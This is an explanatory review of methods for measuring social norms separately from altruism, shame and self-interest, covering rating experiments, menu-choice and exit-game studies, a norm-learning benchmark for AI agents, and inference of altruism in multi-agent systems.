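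The honesty box shows how ratings can be used to measure the full value of a motive. Suppose customers have a sensitivity to money of 1.39, and the owner tries two signs, "Coffee $1" and "Suggested price $1". Under the first sign 80% pay, so their motives for paying are worth $2 in total. Under the second 67% pay, so the motives are worth $1.50. Raters score paying 1.8 points higher than not paying under the first sign and 1.2 points higher under the second. If the sign affects only the norm, the 0.6-point difference in ratings corresponds to the 50-cent difference in motives, so one point is worth about 83 cents. The norm is then worth 1.8 × 0.83 = $1.50 under the first sign. The other 50 cents must come from concern for the seller and fear of being caught.

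The owner can make this calculation without observing customers who have no norm, whereas the experiments that removed one motive at a time required such customers. But she has to assume that a gap of zero on the scale means there is no norm and that every point counts equally. She also needs an exclusion restriction, meaning that the suggested price must affect payments only through the norm. That restriction would fail if onlookers were less bothered by a customer who ignores a suggested price, because part of the 50 cents would then come from fear of their reaction.

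Krupka and Weber's figure of $5.66 probably overestimates the norm component. Their model includes only two motives, money and the norm, so it counts any concern for the recipient as respect for the norm. That concern can't explain why people behaved differently in the two games, since the possible outcomes were the same. But the estimate also draws on choices within each game, where a dictator who gives more is both complying with the norm and helping the recipient.

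### Putting concern for others in the same model

Carpenter and Robbett (2022), in *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, included both motives. They recruited 598 people online. 399 of them each made 45 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, and the other 199 rated the options by Krupka and Weber's method. One option, X, always paid the chooser more than the other, Y. In a third of the choices, the chooser ended up richer than the stranger under either option. In another third she ended up poorer under either option, and in the rest it depended on which she chose. Choosing Y sometimes gave the stranger more money than X did and sometimes less.

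In the model, the value of option X to the chooser is

u(X) = (1 − m) × own payoff + m × stranger's payoff + w × r(X)

where r(X) is the average rating of X, w is the weight on the norm, and m is the weight on the stranger's payoff. The weight m can take one value when the chooser is ahead of the stranger and another when she is behind. If the two payoffs are equal, m is zero. The choice is noisily rational:

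probability of choosing X = exp(k u(X)) / [exp(k u(X)) + exp(k u(Y))]

Given values for the two m's, w, and k, this formula gives a probability for each choice that someone made. The product of these probabilities is the *likelihood*, and the researchers looked for the values that maximized it. They did this once with w fixed at zero, which makes the formula a standard model of concern for others, and once with w free to vary.

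A chooser who is ahead will give up m/(1 − m) dollars to give the poorer stranger $1. Carpenter and Robbett estimated this amount at about $0.52 without the norm term and about $0.32 with it, so nearly 40% of what looked like concern for poorer people was regard for the norm. The weight on a richer stranger's payoff was below 0.1 and hardly changed when the norm term was added. They also estimated that people would pay 80 cents to $1 to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one.

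These amounts evidently average two conditions. About half the choosers had an excuse for selfishness, because a computer would pick X for them if they took too long to decide. Working from the separate estimates gives a less tidy result:

| | No excuse | Excuse available |
|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 194 | 205 |
| Paid to give a poorer person $1, norm left out | 51¢ | 51¢ |
| Paid to give a poorer person $1, norm included | 36¢ | 28¢ |
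| Weight on the norm (w) | 26.5 | 49.3 |
| Improvement in fit from adding the norm | 7.3 | 28.9 |
| Improvement required by the Bayesian criterion | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The last two rows explain why the result is mixed. An extra term almost always makes a model fit better, so statisticians require a minimum improvement before they accept one, measured here as twice the rise in the log-likelihood. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) requires an improvement of 2 for each new term, and the norm term meets this requirement in both conditions. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires an improvement equal to the natural logarithm of the number of observations, and the norm term meets it only where people had an excuse. The drop in concern for poorer people is also less certain without an excuse (p = 0.058) than with one (p < 0.001). The evidence for the fall from $0.52 to $0.32 therefore comes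 mostly from the condition with an excuse.

#### Altruists who turned out to be norm-followers

Carpenter and Robbett also used the data to sort people into types with different motives. Without the norm term, and among people with no excuse, 52% were strong altruists, 42% were moderate altruists, and 6% disliked being behind so much that they would pay to make a richer person poorer. Adding the norm term left the sizes of the groups almost unchanged but showed that most of the moderate altruists' apparent kindness was norm-following. Before, they seemed willing to pay 11 cents to give a poorer person $1. Afterwards, their concern for poorer people was indistinguishable from zero, while their weight on the norm was 54, about twice the average.

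They still put a small positive weight on the payoffs of people richer than themselves, which Carpenter and Robbett interpret as a preference for efficiency. The abstract of the published version, *Measuring socially appropriate social preferences* (2024), describes them as not caring at all about others' outcomes, which is a stronger claim than the 2022 estimates support.

The evidence that strong altruists care little about norms is also weaker. Their estimated weight was only 5, but its p-value of 0.755 implies a margin of error that includes weights up to about 40. Among people with an excuse, the estimate for strong altruists was 44 and clearly above zero. Someone who cares a lot about poorer people will usually do what the norm requires anyway, so it is hard to tell from her choices whether the norm also matters to her.

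### When the ratings repeat the payoffs

If the ratings only restate the payoffs in another form, no amount of data can separate the norm from concern for others. Take a chooser who is ahead, and call the difference between her payoff and the stranger's the gap. Her value for an option is then

u = own payoff − m × gap + w × r

Now suppose the rating falls in a straight line as the gap grows, so that r = r₀ − q × gap. Substituting this gives

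u = own payoff − (m + wq) × gap + w r₀

The last term is the same for every option that leaves her ahead, so it doesn't affect her choices among them. We can infer the sum m + wq from those choices, but not m and wq separately, a problem statisticians call *collinearity*.

Even a partial overlap makes the two motives hard to distinguish. In one choice shown in the instructions for Carpenter and Robbett's experiment, the chooser can take $10.40 and leave the stranger $6.00, or split the money equally at $8.50 each. The estimates without a norm term imply that 65% of people with no excuse would take the $10.40. If raters scored the equal split 1.2 points higher than the unequal one (an invented figure), the estimates with a norm term would imply 64%. The two models explain the remaining third's generosity quite differently, but observing this choice alone would hardly help to decide between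 them.

The norms in this experiment depended on who was ahead. Raters thought helping at a cost was much better than keeping the money when the chooser was ahead (by 0.82 points), but slightly worse when she was behind (by 0.28 points). A general wish to help others could not produce this pattern, so the ratings are not one linear function of the two payoffs.

But this asymmetry is not enough to identify w, the weight on the norm, because the model already allows different concern for richer and poorer people. A person who sympathizes only with people poorer than herself will also help when she is ahead and stop when she is behind. To identify w, the ratings must curve or jump in a way that the two straight lines can't match. Krupka and Weber's ratings do. In their standard game, giving away the first dollar raised the rating by 0.16, while giving the dollar that completed an equal split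 raised it by 0.73. Carpenter and Robbett's estimate of w is reasonably precise, so their ratings must also depart from the straight lines.

Concern for others may also be nonlinear. If doubling an inequality more than doubles how much people mind it, a linear model may attribute the extra generosity to the norm. The bully game is less prone to this error because the possible outcomes are identical, whatever the shape of people's concern for others. To check a claimed norm weight, a reader should therefore look for situations with the same payoffs but different ratings. If there are none, she can check how well a flexible function of the payoffs predicts the ratings, and how much the estimate of w changes when the model allows nonlinear concern for others.

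### Whose idea of the norm?

An average rating may not describe what any particular chooser thinks is right. Carpenter and Robbett tested whether people follow only their own idea of the norm, so that disagreement about the norm looks like concern for others. They simulated choosers who each always picked the option that one of the 199 raters had rated higher. When ahead, the simulated choosers were far more generous than real ones. In the model without norms, their weight on a poorer person's payoff was about 0.9 or higher, compared with 0.34 for real choosers. Adding the average ratings to the model reduced the simulated choosers' weight to roughly zero, while the real choosers' weight stayed above 0.2.

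This rules out a population that follows only private norms, but not one whose members weigh a private norm against money, because the simulation didn't include any concern for money. The raters also earned their bonus by guessing the common view, so their answers may not reliably show what they privately believed.

Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, asked about private beliefs directly. Their 250 participants in Cologne rated actions in four games twice, once according to the opinion of society and once according to their own. About four weeks later, they played the games in a laboratory. The two ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.65 to 0.76 depending on the game, but differed in about half of all cases.

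Both ratings helped to predict what people did. Across the four games, participants behaved as if moving from the worst to the best rating were worth about €4.20 on the personal scale and €2.30 on the social one. Bašić and Verrina compared a model with both norms to models with only one, for each game and for the pooled data, in two treatments. The AIC preferred both norms in nine of the ten comparisons. The stricter BIC preferred both in five, the personal norm alone in four and the social norm alone in one. An analysis that uses only the social rating is therefore likely to miss part of what motivates people, and may attribute it to something else.

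In the second treatment, participants knew from the start that they would have to stand up, say their first names and read out their choices. The weight on the social rating roughly tripled, while the weight on the personal rating barely changed. So some of what an analyst measures as respect for a social norm can be a selfish concern for reputation. The personal rating looks closer to the norm component because it concerns what someone thinks is right, regardless of what others think.

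Researchers who ask people what they personally think is right can't pay them for accuracy, and participants might have said that whatever they felt like doing was right. Bašić and Verrina reply that if they had, money and the social rating would not have improved the prediction of their choices, but both did. Bašić and Verrina also repeated the experiment with a procedure that hid participants' identities from the experimenter, and the results held. But their model has no term for other people's payoffs. Someone who gives because she feels sorry for the recipient will probably also say that giving is right, so the model will count her sympathy as a personal norm.

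#### Agreeing about the rule without following it

Ratings can predict a group's behavior well but predict little about how its members differ. In the experiments reported in *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025), one player could take a bonus that wiped out another player's points. One group's average ratings of selfishness explained 77% of the variation between situations in how selfishly another group behaved. But when 72 people both rated and chose, their ratings did not correlate significantly with their own choices. In a larger sample of 358, the correlation was significant but accounted for only about 13% of the differences between people.

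The raters earned money for matching the majority, so their answers mostly reflected a rule that everyone knew. People agreed about the rule but differed in how much they cared about it. This supports treating the norm's content as shared and letting its weight vary from person to person. However, a close match between average ratings and average choices does not show that any given chooser was following the norm.

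### Could a measured norm explain anything?

If researchers can find a new norm for every situation, they may always be able to explain what people did. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020) accept this criticism of their own field in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*. They argue that ratings limit what a researcher can claim in a given study but still allow norms to vary arbitrarily from one setting to the next.

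Krupka and Weber's method is somewhat more constrained than that. Their raters were different people from those whose choices they wanted to explain, and ratings that pointed the wrong way would have made the predictions fail. They also used the weights on money and the norm from their own experiment to predict behavior in other researchers' games. The predicted changes generally went in the right direction, although the weights from the $10 games predicted too much fairness when only $5 was at stake.

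Kimbrough and Vostroknutov propose a stricter remedy, deriving the norm from the payoffs. In their theory, a person is dissatisfied with an outcome when other available outcomes would have given her more. Her dissatisfaction is the sum of how much more she would have received under each of them. The most appropriate outcome is the one with the lowest total dissatisfaction across everyone.

Suppose a dictator can keep $10, split it equally or give it all away. If she keeps everything, she has no complaint, but the recipient misses out on $5 under one alternative and $10 under the other, for a total of $15. An equal split leaves each of them $5 short of one alternative, for a total of $10. This is the lowest of the three totals, so the equal split is the norm. Now suppose the dictator can also take $2 of the recipient's own money. The totals for keeping $10 and for splitting it equally both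 rise to $17, because taking would have given her $2 more than the first and $7 more than the second. Keeping everything is now as acceptable as splitting equally. Real raters did not judge the two equally acceptable, but in List's game the option to take money raised the rating of giving nothing from −0.75 to −0.26.

The theory makes a testable prediction that, with only two options, the one with the larger total payoff is always the norm, since each person's dissatisfaction with one option is exactly what she would gain from the other. But when the chooser was behind, Carpenter and Robbett's raters thought it more appropriate for her to keep her money, by 0.23 points, even if a sacrifice would have increased the total. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov could reply that a dollar matters more to a poorer person, which they assume elsewhere in the paper.

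The basic theory also implies identical norms in the standard and bully games, because the outcomes are identical, but the raters clearly saw a difference. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov can account for this difference by giving extra weight to losses of money that someone already owns, but they insist that researchers fix such weights before looking at the behavior in question.

The more closely a theory ties norms to payoffs, the less the two vary independently, and the harder it is to tell respect for the norm from concern about the payoffs. The simple theory has trouble explaining why ratings differ between games with the same outcomes, but an observer needs those differences to estimate the norm's weight.

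### Learning the rule from punishments

An observer who can't recruit raters may be able to learn the rule by watching what a community punishes. In *NormGym*, an AI newcomer enters a small simulated community, such as a café. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary rules, for example about which door to use or how to queue. Whenever anyone breaks the rule, a red X marks the offender for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule while pursuing its own goals, and then must complete new tasks without breaking it.

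The most successful model tested, Claude Opus 5, did this in 55.3% of episodes, although it achieved 95.7% of its goals when violations did not count. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0% when it had to work out the rule and 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in learning the norm rather than obeying it. The best human performance on a sample of the rules was 88%.

The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not come within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this belief after seeing other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, and changed it only after it was penalized itself. Fine-tuning a smaller model raised its success rate from zero to at most 13.7% but did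 not make it noticeably better at learning from others.

Ordinary compliance is often weak evidence of a norm, since a customer who uses the left-hand door may just be heading that way. But the 173 moves were strong evidence, because every violation in this simulated community brought an immediate and public sanction, so a single unpunished move that broke a supposed rule was enough to refute it. Outside a simulation, an observer would need many more cases, because people overlook offenses and punish some conduct for reasons unrelated to any norm.

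An observer can learn the rule from sanctions without relying on the demonstrator's choices, but still has to find out what people do when they expect no punishment.

### Different brain activity behind the same choice

Brain activity is another kind of evidence separate from the choices. In a trust game, the second player may return money because she dislikes unequal outcomes, or because she would feel guilty about disappointing the first player. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms Supporting Trust and Reciprocity* describes how researchers model this guilt as the difference between what she thinks the first player expects and what she returns, multiplied by how much she minds.

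Suppose the first player sends her whole $10 and it triples to $30. Returning $15 makes the two players equal and may also be what she expects, so the choice fits both a dislike of inequality and a wish not to disappoint her. If the money had instead grown to $60 without her knowing, someone who disliked inequality would return $30, while someone who only wanted to avoid disappointing her could still return $15.

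In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019) scanned the brains of people playing a modified trust game. They found markedly different patterns of activity for guilt aversion and inequity aversion, even when the two motives led to the same choices. They identified these patterns by relating differences in brain activity between participants to a model of how those participants made their decisions.

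The method therefore depends on choices, because researchers need some situations in which the motives lead to different behavior before they can learn which pattern of activity goes with which motive. After that, a scan might help when the behavior is the same. The study also compares dislike of unequal outcomes with guilt, rather than self-interest with respect for a rule. Dislike of unequal outcomes is mostly a concern about payoffs, and a person can feel guilty about disappointing someone without thinking she has broken any rule. To separate norm-following from fear of punishment in the same way, researchers would first have to find choices that distinguish the two.

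## Letting people choose which situation to face

An observer can learn about people's motives by letting them choose their situation before they choose what to do in it. Two people may share money in the same way when asked, yet differ in whether they wanted to be asked. Someone who likes fair outcomes should welcome the chance to bring one about, or at least not mind it, but someone who shares only because refusing would shame her may pay to avoid being asked.

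### A private choice followed by a public one

Dillenberger and Sadowski (2012), in *Ashamed to be selfish*, model this idea in two stages. First, a woman privately chooses a menu of ways to divide money between herself and a passive recipient. Then she picks one while the recipient watches, and she feels shame if it isn't the division that her own norm ranks highest on that menu. The recipient never learns which menus she turned down, so they assume that choosing a menu causes no shame.

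The value of a menu A to her is

V(A) = max over a in A of [u(a) − g(a, n)]

where u(a) is what division a is worth to her in private, n is the division in the menu that her norm ranks highest, and g is the shame of choosing a when she could have chosen n.

Suppose one menu contains only "$10 for me, nothing for you", and a second menu adds the option of $5 each. The woman privately cares only about her own money, and keeping everything when she could have split it costs her $3 in shame. The first menu is worth $10 to her. From the second she would still keep the $10, which is worth 10 − 3 = $7 and beats the $5 she would get by splitting. She would therefore pay up to $3 to have the fair option removed. Other people would value the same two menus differently:

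| Person | What she does when both options are available | Value of having both | What she would pay to remove the fair option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, no shame | Keeps $10 | $10 | Nothing |
| Selfish, $3 of shame | Keeps $10 | $7 | Up to $3 |
| Selfish, $7 of shame | Splits | $5 | Up to $5 |
| Altruist who values the recipient's $5 at $6 | Splits | $11 | Nothing; she would pay up to $1 to keep it |

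The last two people both split the money, so an experimenter who recorded only the division could not tell them apart. *Ashamed to be Selfish, Second Version* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2008) identifies a condition under which shame leads to the same choices as altruism. The choice of menu distinguishes the two, because a pure altruist never pays to remove an option she could decline.

Dillenberger and Sadowski derive their formula from conditions, or axioms, on how a person chooses between menus. Her choices must be consistent, and tiny changes in the amounts must not reverse a clear preference. Adding the contents of a worse menu to a better one must never improve it, since the additions offer her nothing better and may raise the standard she feels she should meet. The options that make menus worse must also fit a single ranking from least to most proper.

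Under these conditions, an observer can recover u from her choices between single-option menus, where she has nothing to be ashamed of. If adding an option makes a menu worse for her, her norm must rank that option above the others. The amount she would pay to remove that option measures her shame but can understate it. The woman with $7 of shame would pay no more than $5, because she can always avoid the shame by splitting, so the observer learns only that her shame is at least $5.

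With a further axiom, the most proper division is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two people's gains. If gains are measured in dollars, keeping all $10 gives a product of 10 × 0 = 0, and splitting it evenly gives 5 × 5 = 25.

Paying to avoid a fair option is a sign of shame rather than concern for others, but it doesn't show what the shame is about. The person paying may mind the recipient's bad opinion, which is a selfish motive, or may mind breaking a rule, which is not. Avoidance also doesn't show a lack of respect for the rule, since someone who would never break a promise may be careful about making one.

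### Paying to leave

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let people leave a dictator game. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous person in the room. Before the recipients heard about the game, the researchers unexpectedly offered the dictators the option to take $9 instead. If a dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

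Nobody who cares only about payoffs should accept the offer. A selfish dictator does better by keeping $10, and one who cares about the recipient does better by keeping $9 and giving away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators accepted, including nine who had just decided to give something.

The dictators who left the game may have wanted to escape responsibility for the decision, or assumed that the researchers wanted them to leave. To check, Dana and colleagues ran the game again with 21 new dictators and compared them with 24 others who played a private version, in which the recipient received any gift as an unexplained extra payment for an earlier task. Nine of the 21 left the standard game, but only one of the 24 left the private one. Responsibility and the researchers' wishes were much the same in both versions, so most of those who left were probably avoiding what the recipient would expect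 or think.

Dana and colleagues suggest a formula for such people:

U = X − m − α|μ − m|

Here X is the money available, m is the gift, μ is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and α is how much she minds falling short of it. Suppose she thinks the recipient expects $5. If α is above 1, she gives $5 and her value is $5. If α is 0.5, she gives nothing and her value is 10 − 0.5 × 5 = $7.50. In either case, she would rather take $9 and leave. The formula implies that anyone with α above 0.2 will leave, whether or not she planned to give. This fits the finding that the size of the planned gift hardly predicted who left.

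But the formula can't explain everyone's choices. It predicts that anyone who gave more than $1 just to meet expectations would leave, yet 26 of the 43 dictators who planned to give something in the two standard games stayed. In the private game, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something, and none of them left. Concern for the recipient could explain these gifts, as could a norm that people follow even when the recipient will never know. The dictators may also have wanted to impress the researchers, who could still see the gifts.

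### Who stays when leaving is easy

The economists Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber studied the same kind of avoidance in two laboratory experiments, published in 2012. People shared significantly less when they could avoid the situation where sharing was possible, so some of those who shared when they could not avoid it had done so reluctantly. When the researchers paid people to enter the sharing situation, the total amount shared rose, but those who entered gave less on average because the payment attracted the people who shared least.

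When people can choose which situation to face, average generosity in a situation can fall because different people chose it, even if nobody has become less generous. This matters to anyone who estimates a norm from the people present.

Another 2012 study, by Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier, examined the same question in door-to-door fundraising. Fundraisers visited some households without warning. Other households first received a flyer announcing the time of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick for anyone who did not want to be disturbed. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%, although people who enjoy giving should, if anything, have made sure to be at home. When the flyer included the box, donations fell by 28% to 42%, mainly because there were fewer gifts under $10. Many of the people who made small gifts during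 unannounced visits therefore seem to have given in order to get away from the fundraiser politely. Larger gifts were less affected, which suggests that more of those donors wanted to give.

### Guilt about leaving

All these inferences become less certain if people also have feelings about avoiding the situation. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) illustrates this with Norma, an example from earlier work by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma splits money equally with a friend because she cannot bear to be responsible for leaving him with nothing. She would love someone else to make the decision and give her all the money. But if the experimenter offers to do this, accepting would make her responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she declines and splits the money.

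Norma is like the woman with $7 of shame, except that she also feels the shame when choosing the menu. If she picks the menu without the fair option, she gets $10 − $7 = $3, which is less than the $5 from splitting. She will pay nothing to remove the fair option, so an observer using the two-stage model would take her for an altruist.

Asking her to make an even earlier choice, about whether to be offered the menus at all, does not help. Suppose her value for an outcome is

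V = u(x) + e₁(x, M) + e₂(M, O)

where x is the division, M is the menu she picks it from and O is the set of menus on offer. The term e₁ is how she feels about picking x from M, and e₂ is how she feels about picking M from O. Each is zero when she has only one possibility. Bernheim and colleagues prove that any private utility u fits her choices equally well if e₁ and e₂ change to compensate, and that the same holds for any number of stages. An observer can recover u by assuming that the earliest choice carries no feeling, but the choices she has observed cannot test that assumption.

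This objection does not undermine Dana and colleagues' main result. A dictator who takes $9 to leave a $10 game must care about something other than payoffs, whatever she feels about leaving. The objection is stronger against inferring that someone who stays is an altruist, or that the price people will pay to leave measures how much they dislike the situation.

#### Asking people how each option feels

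Bernheim and colleagues propose using people's choices together with their reported feelings. In an online experiment with 2,365 deciders, participants chose between a fairer division, such as $2 each, and a selfish one, such as $4 for themselves and nothing for their partner. They rated how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction each option would bring. The researchers used the choices to work out how much weight people gave each feeling, then applied those weights to the ratings participants gave when a computer imposed the same divisions.

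Participants valued a selfish division $1.03 more on average when the computer imposed it than when they chose it themselves. For the fairer divisions, the difference was only 37 cents. People's choices therefore exaggerated how much they wanted the fair outcome, as one would expect if some of them shared to avoid feeling guilty.

In other rounds, participants could take a payment and leave without their partner knowing. Their ratings implied that they would pay $1.15 to leave with a given sum rather than stay and selfishly choose the same sum, which supports the idea that leaving offers some relief. But they still valued leaving with the money less than having the computer assign it to them, so leaving also felt bad to some degree.

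The exit also made the original game less attractive. Judging by how readily people left, the chance to choose between $2 each and $4 for oneself was worth $4.11 to them. Based on the ratings, the same game was worth $5.01 when there was no exit. Here the usual method exaggerated people's reluctance to face the choice, but it can also err in the other direction, as it would by missing Norma's reluctance altogether.

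Bernheim and colleagues also asked 496 people to imagine a charity collector at the door. Those inclined to give expected to feel more guilt if they chose not to answer than if they were out and saw the visit later on a doorbell camera. The difference was more than 30% of the scale's length. If real households feel the same way, some people who disliked the fundraisers' visits probably opened the door anyway.

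The new method assumes that the ratings cover every feeling that matters and that each feeling carries the same weight in different situations. To test the second assumption, the researchers estimated the weights from the rounds with an exit and used them to predict choices in the ordinary games, which they did well. The results also changed little when participants rated the options before choosing, so people were probably not adjusting their ratings to justify their choices. But a high guilt rating still doesn't show whether someone minds breaking a rule or minds that her partner will find out.

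### When people seek out the occasion

Shame gives people a reason to stay away, but pride can draw them in. Saruya and Yagasaki (2025), in *Norms and Emotions*, include both in a two-stage model. A person compares her action with what she believes others usually do. She feels shame if her action is less admirable than theirs and pride if it is more admirable:

U(x) = u(x) − max(w* − w(x), 0) + β × max(w(x) − w*, 0)

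Here w(x) is how admirable she thinks action x is, w* is how admirable the usual action is, and β is the strength of pride relative to shame.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give a collector $10. In private, keeping the money is worth $10 to her and giving it away is worth nothing. She rates the admirability of giving at $15 and of keeping at $0, and her β is 0.5.

| What she thinks her neighbors do | Value of keeping the $10 at the door | Value of giving it at the door | Value of avoiding the collector |
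|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | $10 | 0.5 × 15 = $7.50 | $10 |
| Give $10 | 10 − 15 = −$5 | $0 | $10 |

If she thinks her neighbors give nothing, she doesn't mind opening the door and keeps her money. If she hears that they all give, she would pay up to $10 not to open the door, but will donate if she does open it. Saruya and Yagasaki note that David Klinowski found this pattern in a 2021 laboratory experiment. People who learned of others' large donations after agreeing to take part gave more, while people who learned of them beforehand were less likely to take part.

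Now suppose β is 0.8 and she thinks her neighbors give nothing. Giving is worth 0.8 × 15 = $12, more than the $10 from staying away, so she will look for the collector even though she would give nothing in private. An observer who treated her eagerness as concern for the charity would be wrong. Her choices between menus could reveal the mistake, because she prefers having both options to having either one alone. Dillenberger and Sadowski's axioms rule out that preference, and someone who cared only about payoffs would not have it either.

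Saruya and Yagasaki use a person's preferences between menus to infer what she believes about other people. If a menu becomes more attractive to her when it gains an option she doesn't choose, that option must have lowered the standard she compares herself with, so she probably thinks other people often choose it. But their model also assumes that choosing a menu causes no pride or shame, which leaves it open to the objection from Bernheim and colleagues.

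### Avoidance in ordinary records

An observer who can't run experiments may still be able to see who avoids a situation. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 study by Samuel Gaertner in which a Black caller phoned white liberals and conservatives. He told them he had dialed the wrong number with his last dime and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask. Anyone who looked only at the completed requests would have overestimated how much the liberals wanted to help.

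Shops, websites and charities often have similar evidence in their records. Suppose a collector stands outside one of a supermarket's two exits. On some days shoppers can see her from the tills, and on others they notice her only when they reach the door. If 40 in 100 give when she surprises them and 25 in 100 give when they can see her from the tills, about 15 in 100 give only when they have no easy way to avoid her. These figures are invented, but the comparison has the same logic as the one using the fundraisers' flyer.

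The observer would need to know that shoppers were otherwise alike on both kinds of day and understood what the collector wanted. She should also check how many use the other exit when there is no collector. Even then, some generous people may leave that way to avoid spending time on a conversation, rather than to avoid the pressure to give.

An observer learns less from someone who walks past the collector and gives. She may care about the charity, enjoy being seen to give, feel too guilty to use the other door, or not have noticed the collector in time.

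## Observing the same people in different company

An observer can also learn about a person's motives by watching how she acts around different people. If she cares about others, her reasons to act change with what the people around her need, but they may stay the same if she is following a rule or serving her own interests.

Suppose Ana works at a café and often refills the coffee machine. Refilling is worth an amount w to her whoever is there, and she also gives a weight λ to each dollar that her colleague gains. A refill is worth $4 to Ben, who drinks a lot of coffee, and $1 to Cleo. If Ana behaves as though refilling were worth $3 on shifts with Ben and $1.50 on shifts with Cleo, then

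w + 4λ = 3

w + λ = 1.5

Subtracting one equation from the other gives λ = 0.5, so w = $1. Ben's shifts alone would have given the observer one equation with two unknowns.

In practice, the observer has to infer from Ben and Cleo's behavior what they gain, and that behavior may also reflect how they feel about Ana. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis work out when an observer can infer both the gains and the feelings at once.

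### Altruism as a weight on other people's rewards

In their model, the reward of agent i in a group of n agents is

R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + [λ_i / (n − 1)] × Σ r_k(s, a_k)

where the sum runs over the other members of the group. The agent's own reward, r_i, depends on the situation s and its own action a_i. Its altruism level, λ_i, is 0 if it is selfish and 1 if it cares as much about its companions' average reward as about its own. At −1, it values harming them as much as it values its own gains.

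A companion's reward depends on the situation and the companion's own actions, so Ana's concern for Ben affects her choices only through the situations those choices lead to. For example, she refills the machine now because Ben will find it full later.

The theory assumes that the group is in a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which every agent is noisily rational, looks ahead and responds correctly to what the others do, including their mistakes. This assumption lets the model explain some conventions without a norm. If everyone else behind the counter keeps to the left, Ana avoids collisions by doing the same.

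### Why regrouping helps

Even an observer who knows everyone's altruism level can determine each agent's own reward from watching one group only up to potential shaping, which shifts reward between points in time without changing any choice. Watching the same agent with a new companion can remove this ambiguity. Cleo behaves differently from Ben, so Ana's actions lead to different situations when she is with Cleo, much as they would in a different café. To check whether the companions differ enough, Villin and Dimitrakakis use essentially the same rank condition that Rolland and colleagues used for different environments.

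Their main theorem covers the case where the observer doesn't know the altruism levels. Suppose the total number of agents is one more than the group size, the observer sees each agent in two groups, and every such pair of groups satisfies the rank condition. Then she can recover the altruism levels exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant. For groups of two, she needs only three people and three shifts: Ana with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Ana with Cleo. Three groups can also be enough for larger groups.

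To see why, suppose the observer wrongly raises Ana's λ from 0.5 to 1. The observer must then change something else to cancel the extra concern. She could lower w, but w would have to be −$1 to match the shifts with Ben and $0.50 to match those with Cleo. She could instead halve what a refill is worth to Ben and Cleo. This would fit Ana's behavior exactly, but Ben's and Cleo's own choices would no longer fit. She could also change how much Ana values her future prospects, but this would not cancel the extra concern, because the rank condition allows only a change that is the same in every situation and the extra concern is greater when Ben is short of coffee.

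Villin and Dimitrakakis reject these three adjustments one at a time and then conclude that no combination of them would work either, though they could have spelled out that last step. The argument also works only if the companions' fortunes vary. If Ben and Cleo were equally content whatever happened, Ana's altruism would not affect what she did.

### How well it works in simulations

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods for estimating the rewards and altruism levels. Both start with assumptions about which values are likely and then look for values that also fit the records. The direct method computes the equilibrium that a candidate set of values implies and checks how probable the recorded actions would be under it. The policy-first method first estimates how each group behaves, then scores each candidate by how close that behavior is to a noisily rational response, so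 it doesn't have to compute an equilibrium. In the main test, the policy-first method took about 6 minutes and the direct method took 103.

That test used randomly generated games with 512 situations. Four simulated agents, with altruism levels between −5 and 5, played in groups of three. The researchers kept the total number of recordings the same whether they came from one group or from all four groups. In the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1.

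| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Regrouping made a large difference to the policy-first method and a much smaller one to the direct method, which did well with only one group. The direct method's starting assumptions may have made up for some of the missing information. Villin and Dimitrakakis found that both methods relied on such assumptions. When almost all own rewards started out equally likely, the estimates of those rewards were no better than guesses.

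The errors are also larger than they look, because they are averages of squared differences. If guessing means picking a level at random between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 points. That is good on a ten-point scale, but a selfish agent is only one point away from an agent that cares about others as much as itself.

#### Altruistic partners who did not help

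The second test was a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One wanted to cook soup, one wanted to deliver it, and one wanted to do both. Their altruism levels were between −0.25 and 0, so some of them would give up a little to get in a colleague's way, for example by blocking the pot.

After estimating the chefs' rewards, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner. They gave it the replaced chef's own estimated reward, plus the remaining chef's estimated reward multiplied by an altruism level they chose. With the policy-first method and recordings of all three pairs, the partner behaved almost exactly like one given the true rewards. With MAMQL, an existing method that they adapted to the same reward formula, raising the partner's altruism level did not make the remaining chef better off, and sometimes made him worse off.

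For example, a chef who blocks the pot out of spite might look like a chef who enjoys standing there. A partner that wants to please him would then leave him at the pot instead of helping with the soup.

This demonstrates the danger well, but it doesn't compare the methods fairly, because MAMQL was given data from only one pair of chefs. When the policy-first method also had only one pair, its error in how well the remaining chef did was 0.330, compared with 0.450 for MAMQL. Its error fell to 0.025 with all three pairs, so most of the improvement came from regrouping the chefs.

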